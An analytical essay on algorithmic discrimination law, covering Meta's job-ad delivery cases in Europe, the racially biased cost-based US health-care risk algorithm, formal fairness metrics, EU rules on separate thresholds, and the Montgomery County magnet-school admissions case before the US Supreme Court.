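Meta can try to justify its system only if the discrimination is indirect. Its best justification would be that users prefer relevant adverts and that small employers cannot afford to show adverts to people who will never apply. A garage with 50 euros to spend, for example, has a legitimate reason to want mechanics to see its vacancy.

Meta has already changed its system in the United States, which weakens that defence. It agreed to settle a US Justice Department case about housing adverts in 2022, and Dotto reports that it has modified its algorithm for housing, job and credit adverts there. Verfassungsblog (2022) noted at the time that the new measures would apply only in the United States. Meta would have to explain why Dutch and French employers need the unmodified system when it was able to change it for American employers. It might be able to do so if it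 had evidence that the American changes made adverts much less effective.

Calling the discrimination direct would remove the need for this argument but make the claim harder to prove. Campaigners with audience figures can show a disadvantage without knowing how the software works. To prove direct discrimination, they would need to show that the software used sex or a sufficiently close proxy. Most of that evidence would be inside Meta, so the indirect claim was the sensible choice for outsiders.

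A strict ban on using sex to deliver adverts could also stop Facebook from correcting the imbalance. To balance the audience for the garage's advert, Facebook might show it to more women who do not follow car pages, which would mean passing over some men because they are men. If every use of sex in delivery counts as direct discrimination, those men might have a claim unless the law accepts the correction as positive action. Bremen's automatic preference for women failed partly for this reason. A man loses much less by not seeing an advert than by missing a promotion, and Meta could reduce the conflict by adding views for women without taking any from men, though someone would have to pay for the extra views.

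### Unfair sorting without a protected group

Both decisions depended on the system's choices differing between men and women. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that most discrimination statutes do not apply if software creates a new class of people that does not correlate with any protected characteristic. Treating that class worse can still be unfair, for example by reinforcing social inequality.

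An employer that pays well might have an application form that loads badly on old phones. People with old phones would give up and stop clicking on its adverts, so Facebook's software would learn not to show them similar jobs. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, if 200 of each had old phones, the adverts would reach 800 men and 800 women, and an auditor checking for sex discrimination would find a balanced audience. But 400 people would have lost access to these adverts because of a badly designed form. Many of them may own old phones because they are poor, and most discrimination statutes do not cover poverty.

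France has partly closed this gap by prohibiting discrimination based on economic vulnerability. The Défenseur used that ground in another 2025 decision, about a French platform that pays people for small online tasks such as data entry. Researchers who examined the platform's algorithms found an opaque certification and scoring system that could reduce workers' points and therefore their income. The Défenseur concluded that this created a risk of indirect discrimination against people who were already economically vulnerable.

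Adding poverty to the list of protected grounds would help the owners of old phones if they could show that most of them were poor. It would not help a group with nothing in common except a pattern in their data, such as people who scroll quickly late at night. They have no shared history of exclusion and will probably never discover that the software groups them together. They also can't easily organise or find a comparator.

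Aristotle's test of relevance needs no protected group, so it might seem better suited to people sorted by scrolling speed, which has nothing to do with whether someone would make a good accountant. Facebook could answer that its software predicts clicks, and that scrolling speed is relevant to those. A court would then have to decide whether a job advert is meant to collect clicks cheaply or to give suitable people a chance to apply, and it has no reason to consider that question under discrimination law unless a protected group is at a disadvantage.

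Data protection law may offer another route. The organisations behind the Dutch and French cases also complained to the data protection authorities in both countries, and Bannor stresses that EU law requires companies to process personal data fairly. That duty protects people who scroll quickly as much as it protects women or members of ethnic minorities. In 2022, however, Verfassungsblog called both EU discrimination law and data protection law inadequate for automated discrimination. To use the duty against Facebook, a regulator would also have to decide which differences between users make it unfair to show them different jobs.

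## A health-care algorithm in the United States: equal scores for unequal need

Facebook's software predicts clicks, which are a poor guide to who would do a job well. Many American hospitals had a similar problem when they decided who needed extra care using software that scored patients by their predicted medical costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

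The extra care came from programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume those are the patients with the greatest needs. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI’s Biases* names the developer of the cost-based tool as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

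The sample consisted of 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients whom the hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. The software used their age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs, but not their race. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

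Yet the software predicted cost, as its makers intended, about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But cost understated black patients' need, because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis.

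Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, demands from jobs and children, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. In one trial they cite, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more preventive care. Obermeyer's study does not establish how much each reason contributed, and it does not need to, for much the same reason that Mr Essop did not have to explain why minority candidates failed the Home Office's exam. Whatever lowered the spending, a more accurate prediction of cost would not have removed the gap in health.

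### Changing the target

The researchers then built three new models from the same hospital's records, again leaving out race. Each predicted a different target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Black patients in this group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
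| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected. These programmes save money by preventing emergencies, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a better target than total cost, even for a hospital that wants to save money. The model that predicted avoidable cost selected more black patients than the total-cost model did, and the patients it selected accounted for more of the avoidable spending.

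People often quote a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes to replacing cost with a measure of illness. The figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the two at the margin were equally ill. They never replaced a healthy patient with a sicker one of the same race. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but the rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is the better guide to what changing the algorithm's target would do.

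Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black. Enrolling patients at random from each level of the score would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among black patients than among white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The test used past records, so it does not show what happened in hospitals afterwards, but it is good evidence that most of the problem came from the original target.

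Later research has mostly confirmed this diagnosis, but it has also shown that the remedy is more complicated. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same three targets by measuring how much data a model needs to learn about each group. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed significantly between Black and white patients when the target was total cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) also warns that spending data may carry racial disparities into a model.

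A model can underestimate some groups' risk even when it does not predict cost. UC Davis Health in California built a model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, checked it on 114,311 people and found that it underestimated the risk of hospitalisation for African American, Hispanic, Asian American and multiracial patients relative to white patients, and for people in less healthy neighbourhoods.

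### Similar patients, similar chances

Did the original system treat like patients alike? Computer scientists have a precise way to ask. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the definition of individual fairness that most later work uses:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

- *x* and *y* are any two people.
- *M* is the decision rule, and *M(x)* is the set of chances it gives *x* of each possible outcome.
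- *D* measures how far apart two such sets of chances are. If the only outcomes are yes and no, it can simply be the difference between two probabilities of a yes.
- *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision.
- The sign ≤ means that the rule may not treat two people more differently than they are.

Suppose Ruth and Helen each have five chronic conditions. Their insurers spent $12,000 on Ruth last year and $6,000 on Helen, who has no car and missed several specialist appointments. The hospital's system gives Ruth an 80 per cent chance of a place on the programme and Helen a 30 per cent chance, so D is 0.5.

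| How the hospital measures difference | d(Ruth, Helen) | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in past cost, divided by $10,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Difference in number of conditions, divided by 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Fails |

Both rows describe the same system. Ruth and Helen differ enough in cost that their chances are allowed to be quite different, but if they are compared by need, they are the same and their chances must be equal. The result also depends on the scale, since dividing the costs by $20,000 would reduce the first distance to 0.3 and the system would fail the cost test too.

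Westen would recognise the difficulty. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that the definition replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair measure of distance. Dwork and colleagues thought a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply that measure. This would at least make the choice public, whereas the American hospitals had adopted cost with little public discussion.

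The definition also covers only half of Aristotle's formula, because it limits differences in treatment but never requires any. Imagine a third patient, Joan, who also cost $6,000 but has a single condition. If the system gives her a 30 per cent chance, the same as Helen, D is zero and the pair passes whichever distance the hospital uses, even though Helen is much sicker. A hospital that gave every patient the same chance in a raffle would also pass. Equal scores for unequal need are therefore not in themselves a breach of individual fairness. Helen's complaint about being scored the same as Joan resembles that of Deliveroo's striking riders, whom the company ranked alongside people who had overslept.

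In return, the inequality avoids some absurd results of stricter formulas. A lender can let the chance of a loan fall gradually with income, so it doesn't have to approve applicants with no income just because each applicant differs only slightly from the next. A fixed threshold is harder to defend, because patients just above and just below the 97th percentile are nearly identical by any sensible measure, but only those above it go forward automatically.

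Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, instead propose comparing a person with a counterfactual version of the same person. If Helen is black, we would ask what score she would have had if she had been white, including any differences that would have made to her past. Her spending might have been higher, in which case a system that relied on spending would fail this test. The test comes closer to capturing what was wrong in this case, but it requires a model of how race affects everything else, and they accept that data alone generally cannot identify the right one.

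### Preserving a bias or changing it

In a 2021 article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divided statistical measures of fairness into two kinds. They call a measure *bias preserving* if a perfectly accurate system would always pass it. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, explains that such measures take existing social conditions as a neutral baseline. Even a perfectly accurate system can fail a *bias-transforming* measure, so whoever uses one has to consider whether the existing differences between groups are acceptable.

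Equal error rates are bias preserving, because a system that makes no errors has an error rate of zero for every group. Calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for each group, is also bias preserving. The main bias-transforming measure is *demographic parity*, which requires a system to select the same proportion of each group.

The distinction explains how the hospitals' system could look fair. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same future costs, and a system that predicted costs perfectly would have passed too. Neither test would have revealed that equally ill people received different amounts of care.

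But whether a measure preserves bias depends on the target. If a hospital could predict illness perfectly and gave places to the sickest patients, it would satisfy the same supposedly conservative measures and also enrol many more black patients. A better target can therefore achieve much of what Wachter and colleagues want from a bias-transforming measure.

Demographic parity would have done harm here. Black patients accounted for 11.9 per cent of the records and 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold. On those figures, the system put forward about 4.5 per cent of black patients and 2.8 per cent of white patients. Equalising these rates would have cut the black share of places by about a third, although black patients were already getting too few places for how ill they were. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the system favoured black patients.

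The same figures would also complicate a claim of indirect discrimination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the system as lawful but not right. A European court might have found it unlawful, but a black claimant would first have had to persuade the judges to compare black and white patients who were equally ill, rather than all black patients with all white patients.

A more refined measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares groups after dividing people by some relevant feature. Among patients with four conditions, for example, it would compare the black share of those selected with the black share of those refused. Dividing patients by illness would probably have exposed the problem, but dividing them by predicted cost would have hidden it again. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination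 Laws*, applied this measure and demographic parity to three well-known datasets. The same method of reducing bias performed differently on each, and they concluded that the lawfulness of such a system depends on the case and its justification.

### Green's argument for looking beyond the decision

Ben Green thinks all these measures share the deeper fault of examining a decision in isolation. His main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants awaiting trial will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants whom the police did not arrest again within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labeled "high risk". The manufacturer replied that black and white defendants with that label were similarly likely to reoffend.

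Both can be true at once, as some invented figures show. Suppose 50 of 100 black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants would reoffend:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Of those, would reoffend | 35 (70%) | 21 (70%) |
| Labelled high risk by mistake | 15 of the 50 who would not reoffend (30%) | 9 of the 70 who would not reoffend (13%) |

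The label means the same for both groups, but a black defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive it by mistake. A tool cannot satisfy both standards of fairness unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Computer scientists call this the impossibility of fairness.

More importantly, Green argues that using even a perfect tool would punish black communities for conditions that others had imposed on them. The tool would satisfy both standards and label 50 black and 30 white defendants correctly, and judges might then detain them all. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness and proposes a substantive version, drawing partly on MacKinnon's work on hierarchy.

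Green's version covers both the conditions that precede a decision and the consequences that follow it. Governments can reduce the differences between groups through education, welfare and housing. They can also make a bad score less harmful, for example by offering high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them. Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without observing an increase in reoffending. He would ask whether an algorithm can help only after considering such reforms.

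For the hospital, the upstream reform is to make care easier to reach, so that spending follows illness more closely. The downstream reform is to hire more nurses, so that less depends on being in the top 3 per cent. Another reason to look downstream, given in *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, is that patients with an equal chance of a place may not be equally likely to take it up. Enrolment depends on trust, language and whether staff can contact them. At UC Davis, some patients said other demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling at different times.

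One objection to Green is that a hospital has to fill its places this month and cannot wait for better housing policy. He allows formal methods where neither the differences between groups nor the consequences of a decision reflect a social hierarchy, but he expects such cases to be uncommon when the stakes are high. He also lists the *Science* study among the audits typical of the formal approach. If so, the formal approach can achieve a good deal, because changing the algorithm's target removed most of the measured disparity without requiring agreement on a theory of oppression.

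The word "escaping" in Green's title is also too strong. He accepts that an imperfect tool will still violate one of the two standards as long as the groups differ. His reforms can reduce that difference and the harm that follows from it. This is a strong argument about pretrial detention, where a judge can often choose an alternative to jail, but a weaker one about a scarce benefit, because someone still has to decide who goes without.

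### A better target or separate thresholds

A hospital that discovers such a disparity has two obvious repairs. It can predict illness instead of cost, or it can keep the cost score and set a lower threshold for black patients. Suppose it currently requires a score of 97. It considers lowering that to 94 for black patients, or instead taking everyone whose records show at least four chronic conditions:

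| Patient | Actual conditions | Conditions on record | Cost score | One threshold for cost | Separate thresholds | Four or more recorded conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient A | 5 | 5 | 95 | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Black patient B | 2 | 2 | 95 | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| White patient C | 5 | 5 | 96 | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| White patient D | 2 | 2 | 98 | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
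| Black patient E | 5 | 2 | 95 | Refused | Accepted | Refused |

The better target gives the right answer for the first four patients. Separate thresholds help A, who deserves a place, but they also help B, who is healthier than C. They correct a group's average and cannot distinguish the people within it. They do not help C, a seriously ill white patient whose spending was low, perhaps because she lives far from a hospital.

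E's case shows why separate thresholds should not be dismissed. Doctors have missed three of her conditions, so a target based on diagnoses understates her need, as one based on cost does. If black patients are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, no field in the records may measure need equally well for everyone. Separate thresholds can then reach people whom even a better target misses.

The repairs also differ in the information they need. Both require data on race during design, to detect the disparity and check that the repair works. Once the hospital has chosen the better target, it can select patients without knowing their race, whereas separate thresholds require that information for every decision. The researchers counted anyone who identified as black as black, including people who also identified with another race. That rule is reasonable for a study, but with separate thresholds,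 a patient's answer to a question about race could determine whether they get a nurse.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. But using race to correct a faulty measure of need differs from treating it as a biological fact, so the trend doesn't settle whether an algorithm should include race. Gupta and colleagues, who are also worried about racism in medicine, advise developers to consider race as a factor without assuming that it causes the outcome.

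### Are separate thresholds lawful in the European Union?

The question could easily arise in Europe. The SCORE2 algorithm predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, it performs worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. A Dutch hospital might find that SCORE2 underestimates the risk for one ethnic group and lower the threshold for treating that group.

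The EU's Race Equality Directive covers health care. A patient from another group who falls just short of the ordinary threshold could argue that the hospital would have treated her but for her ethnic origin. That looks like direct discrimination, and good motives would not be a defence for the hospital, just as they were not for Eastleigh's council. Finding a better measure of risk for everybody would be much safer.

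The hospital might call its threshold positive action. But EU law allows member states to adopt such measures without requiring them to, and Weerts and colleagues point out that some national laws do not cover private organisations. The Court of Justice has also been strict, at least in cases about jobs for women. Its rulings on Bremen's parks department and on teachers' promotions permit employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man only if the preference is not automatic. In *Abrahamsson* it struck down a policy that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man.

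If we treat the score as a qualification, a lower threshold resembles the policy in *Abrahamsson* because it gives automatic preference to people with lower scores. Weerts and colleagues also ask how a court would treat two candidates with scores of 0.90 and 0.92. The scores may be far too uncertain to distinguish the candidates, even though they look exact enough to rank them.

Their main argument is that corrections to a model often should not count as positive action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral, and they identify three versions of this mistake. People assume that the data are neutral, although past spending was a distorted record of need; that the model is neutral, although it may predict better for one group than for another; and that algorithmic decision-making is neutral, although people chose the target and the threshold. If the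 score understates one group's need, correcting it prevents discrimination and gives nobody an advantage.

The Dutch equality body took this view of the dating app Breeze. The company had asked whether adjusting its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The equality body answered that it would not, and that the company was obliged to act. This opinion supports Weerts and colleagues, but it does not bind a court, and being shown to more users is a less scarce benefit than a place on a medical programme.

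Classifying a correction as something other than positive action doesn't make it lawful either. The hospital must still show that it has not treated the refused patient worse because of her ethnic origin. Its best argument is that two patients with the same score are not in comparable situations if the score understates the risk for one of them. Patients should be compared by their actual risk, and by that standard the separate thresholds treat like patients alike.

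A threshold that varies by ethnicity works for groups but not for individuals. Patient C was sicker than patient B, but the hospital would have refused C and accepted B because of a statistical fact about other people. Courts rejected such reasoning about Roma travellers at Prague Airport and about male drivers in *Test-Achats*, however accurate the generalisation. Those rulings make such a threshold hard to defend when a better measure of individual need is available. If none is available, the case for the threshold as a way to prevent discrimination is much stronger, because the alternative is to keep using a score that the hospital knows is wrong.

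Weerts and colleagues want the law to go further and impose a positive duty to prevent harm. The Dutch ruling against Meta lends some support to such a duty, but in an older judgment, *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the Court of Justice refused to make an employer design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. A hospital could similarly argue that it did not cause the inequalities in its patients' records and need not compensate for them. That argument is less convincing when the hospital chose to use those records to measure need. How American law will treat such corrections is a separate question, and part of the dispute over Colorado's AI law.

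The hospital could reduce its legal risk by using the lower threshold only to decide whose records a doctor should review. The Court of Justice has accepted outreach more readily than quotas, and a doctor who assessed each patient individually would provide something like the saving clause in the teachers' case. But this compromise relies on doctors to notice what the score has missed. Doctors at the American hospital had that opportunity but enrolled barely more black patients than a random draw at each score would have.

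## School admissions in Montgomery County, Maryland: proxy discrimination alleged against a diversity measure

Montgomery County, a school district outside Washington, D.C., sets lower test-score thresholds for children at poorer schools, without looking at any child's race. The Association for Education Fairness, a group of Asian American parents, alleges that the county chose its admissions rules to reduce the number of Asian American children at four selective middle schools. In October 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

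### From an aptitude test to a lottery

The four schools run advanced "magnet" programmes in science or the humanities. The court documents in Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026) show why the county changed its admissions. In 2013–14 black and Hispanic children made up nearly half of its pupils but held less than 15 per cent of the magnet places. Asian American children made up 14.8 per cent of pupils and held nearly half of the places. The county considered only children whose parents applied, and those children then sat an aptitude test.

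After consultants recommended changes in 2016, the county began what it called a field test of a new system. Staff screened every fifth grader and gave less priority to children who had equally able classmates at their local school. They later compared each child's test score only with scores from schools with similar levels of poverty, a practice called *local norming*. Some school board members openly wanted the programmes to reflect the county's population. One warned that nothing would change if the county expanded access "blindly".

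Covid then made the in-person aptitude test impractical, and in 2021 the county switched to a lottery. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains that a lottery was simple to run and avoided ranking children by tiny differences in their scores. To enter, a child needs top grades in the relevant subjects and a score at or above the 85th percentile, again after local norming. The county offers qualified children who are not selected advanced lessons at their local schools.

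Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* converts these thresholds to a single scale for the whole county. To enter the science lottery, a child at one of the lowest-poverty schools needed a score at the 93rd percentile, while a child at one of the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. Asian American children disproportionately attend the low-poverty schools. Their share of offers changed as follows:

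| Programme | Average in the three years before the field test | Last year of the field test (2020) | First lottery (2021) | Share of children considered in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takoma Park (science) | 45.6% | 35.4% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Eastern (humanities) | 31.4% | 23.9% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| Clemente (science) | 66.0% | 44.4% | 29.3% | 16.5% |
| Martin Luther King (humanities) | 58.2% | 24.3% | 32.0% | 16.5% |

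The school board says in its brief that the Asian American share rose at two schools under the lottery, but the court's figures show a rise only at Martin Luther King. White children, as well as Black and Hispanic children, gained from the earlier changes. In the humanities programme now at Martin Luther King, the white share of offers rose from 18.7 to 34.6 per cent during the field test.

### "Because of" or "in spite of"

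In Britain, Mr Essop could challenge the Home Office's exam by showing its unequal results, but under the US Constitution that would not have been enough. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed a written test far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this did not by itself violate equal protection. Some American statutes forbid unjustified disparate impact, but a neutral policy breaches the Constitution only if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose.

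*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) explains what counts as a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. The legislators must have foreseen that women would be disadvantaged, but the Court upheld the law. A challenger has to show that officials acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

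Officials rarely admit to such a purpose. Under *Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about a suburb's refusal to allow new housing, judges look for evidence of it in the policy's history, the events leading up to it, officials' statements, departures from normal procedure and its effects. If they find such a purpose, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Otherwise the policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

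*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made this rule much more important for schools. The Supreme Court ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the Court objected that the programmes lacked measurable objectives and an end point, used race negatively and relied on stereotypes. A university could still consider an applicant's account of how race had affected her life. The dissenting justices pointed out that universities could also use neutral factors such as income to recruit students, and some of these factors correlate with race.

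The majority warned, however, that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". A school that wants a more diverse intake now has to use neutral criteria, and its opponents can call those criteria disguised racial preferences. According to Chalkbeat's *Appeals court* (2026), the Trump administration's Education Department has pushed districts to end diversity policies that rely on race-neutral factors.

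### Two reasons for dismissal

The parents sued in 2020 over the field test, and Judge Paula Xinis let that claim go ahead. When the county kept the lottery, the parents challenged that instead, and in 2022 she dismissed the case for two independent reasons. The first was that Asian American children still made up a larger share of those offered places than of those considered, so the lottery had no disparate impact on them.

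Her second reason was that nothing suggested a discriminatory purpose. Covid had prompted the lottery, a working group of officials had designed it, and the county by then had a new superintendent and a largely new board. The pandemic explains why the county dropped the aptitude test, but it is a less convincing explanation for local norming, which the county carried over from the field test, or for keeping the lottery after schools reopened. The school board answers that the county already used lotteries for other programmes and that this one had worked well.

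The parents had also offered indirect evidence that local norming mattered. Asian American children made up about 35 per cent of those with the highest maths results on a state test, but received only 48 of the 200 science places, or 24 per cent. Xinis thought chance could explain the gap as well as local norming could. That is wrong if Asian American children made up 35 per cent of the lottery pool, because they would then have had less than a one in a thousand chance of receiving 48 or fewer places. But the county used a different test for admissions, and the parents did not know who was in the pool.

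In February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, upheld the dismissal in a short opinion. The parents conceded that they could not show disparate impact under the court's earlier decision in *Coalition for TJ*, which bound the judges.

In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the parents asked the Supreme Court whether a plaintiff must show a disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. The docket shows that the justices took the case on 19 October but substituted a narrower question. They will decide whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that the targeted group suffered an overall disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool. The latest entry, dated 6 November, gives the parents until 10 December to file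 their main brief and the school board until 19 January 2027.

### Fewer seats than what?

Suppose 1,000 children apply for 200 seats, and 400 of them belong to one racial group. Under the old rule the group won 140 seats, and under a new rule it wins 100. Suppose also that 300 of the applicants meet a common academic standard and that 180 of those belong to the group. Whether the new rule has harmed the group depends on the baseline:

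| Baseline | Seats the group would have | Compared with its actual 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule | 140 | 40 fewer now |
| Its share of all applicants (40%) | 80 | 20 more now |
| Its share of applicants who meet the standard (60%) | 120 | 20 fewer now |

Children in the group are still more likely than other children to get a seat, but the gap has narrowed. Their chance is now 25 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for the others, whereas it used to be 35 per cent, compared with 10 per cent.

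An obvious weakness of the applicant-pool baseline is that officials could write down a plan to cut the group from 140 seats to exactly 80 because of its race, carry it out, and face no constitutional claim. Justice Samuel Alito, whom the parents' petition quotes, objected that this baseline lets officials discriminate "with impunity" against any group that keeps outperforming the others.

Judge Toby Heytens of the Fourth Circuit made the main argument against comparing a policy with its predecessor. He thought the comparison would make each group's results under the old policy a minimum, and so make it very hard to change a policy that had been hurting another group. Defenders of the comparison can reply that a plaintiff must prove a discriminatory purpose as well as a loss of seats. But officials trying to correct a racial disparity will normally talk about race, and a plaintiff can quote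 them as evidence of purpose. Heytens's worry is therefore serious for the governments most likely to attempt such a correction.

The makeup of the applicant pool can also change because the county counts applicants differently. In 2017, when parents still had to apply, Asian American children made up 31.7 per cent of the pool for Takoma Park. Once the county counted every fifth grader as an applicant, their share fell to 13.2 per cent by 2021. They received 20.8 per cent of offers that year, well above their share of the new pool but far below their share of the old one. The county had a good reason to screen everyone, but doing so also made its policy easier to defend.

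### The appeals courts divide

Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, known as TJ, is among the highest-ranked public schools in the United States. In 2019, 71.5 per cent of its pupils were Asian American, and the next year it admitted ten or fewer black children. The local board then dropped the school's entrance tests and set aside places for children from each middle school. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (King, Heytens and Rushing, 2023), the judges ruled two to one for the board. The majority found no disparate impact, because Asian American children still received a larger share of offers than of applications, and no discriminatory intent. Judge Allison Rushing dissented, objecting that governments could now pass neutral laws with openly racial motives as long as the targeted group ended up no worse off than others.

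The First Circuit followed this approach in a case about Boston's selective schools, although a trial judge had found that three of the seven committee members had some racial animus. In March 2026 a Boston judge read the First Circuit's ruling as requiring a comparison with all school-age children in the district, not just applicants, so even courts that require a group benchmark disagree about which one to use.

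The Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in a case about New York's specialised high schools. The plaintiffs alleged that the city had changed the eligibility rules for a programme for low-income children to exclude Asian Americans. The number of Asian American children admitted rose in some years, but the judges held that a policy that excludes some people because of their race is still subject to strict scrutiny even if it "underperforms" against the group as a whole.

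The Third Circuit joined it in a Philadelphia case on 2 February 2026, the day before the Fourth Circuit ruled on Montgomery County. Philadelphia had started automatically admitting qualified children from six zip codes to its four most competitive high schools, while qualified children from elsewhere had to enter a lottery. The trial judge saw no discrimination, reasoning that children of all races were treated the same within the six zip codes, and likewise outside them (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024)). Justice McIntyre had rejected the same reasoning in *Andrews*.

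Hardiman (2026), in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, looked instead at how the district had chosen the favoured areas. Five of the six zip codes had black and Hispanic majorities. The official whose office chose them testified that it had considered only which areas sent the fewest children to the four schools, not race. But the district had also set a target to bring the black and Hispanic share of qualified pupils closer to their share of the population, and its head of equity testified that race was "always a consideration". The appeals court held that a jury could find both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory impact, and sent the case back. It added that a fall in a group's total could prove impact, but so could other evidence.

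All four courts require some discriminatory impact as well as a discriminatory purpose, so the Montgomery County board denies that there is a real split. But the courts disagree about what proves impact, which is the question the justices chose. Even if the parents win, the lottery might survive, because they would still have to overcome Xinis's separate finding that they had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory purpose.

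### An individual right or wider access

The parents think it is a mistake to look for a group baseline, because the right to equal protection belongs to individuals. If officials turn a girl away because she is Asian American, it does not help her that many other Asian American girls got in. The Hong Kong ruling on separate grading for boys and girls rested on the same principle, which is among the most attractive parts of formal equality. Somin (2026), whose wife represented the parents in the TJ case, argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that evidence of an unconstitutional motive should shift the burden of proof to the government.

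Formal equality is harder to apply to a rule that does not mention race. Suppose Mei, who is Asian American, and Tom, who is white, attend the same low-poverty school and both score at the 90th percentile for the county. Neither can enter the science lottery, but a child at a high-poverty school who scores at the 65th percentile can. Mei cannot say that she would have qualified but for her race, because Tom did not qualify either. She has to argue that the county chose the thresholds to limit the number of Asian American children admitted. If it did, Tom is also a victim, much as Mrs Nikolova, who is not Roma, was a victim when the electricity company hung its meters out of reach in a Roma district. The lead plaintiff in Philadelphia is in a similar position, since her daughter is black, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

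The county's supporters see a legitimate effort to find able children whom the old system missed. When Xinis dismissed the case, the head of the community organisation CASA welcomed wider access to advanced courses regardless of a child's address, income or race, in a statement that Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC published. A defender of formal equality could at least partly agree. A child who reaches the 60th percentile in a struggling school may be as able as a child with every advantage who reaches the 93rd, and if so, the principle requires treating them alike. But a gap of 33 percentile points is large, and the argument would be stronger with evidence that children who qualify under each threshold do equally well afterwards.

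Each side is making the argument that the other usually makes. Parents who want officials to ignore race are asking judges to consider the history and effects of a neutral rule, while a board that had wanted more diverse schools defends its lottery as "colorblind".

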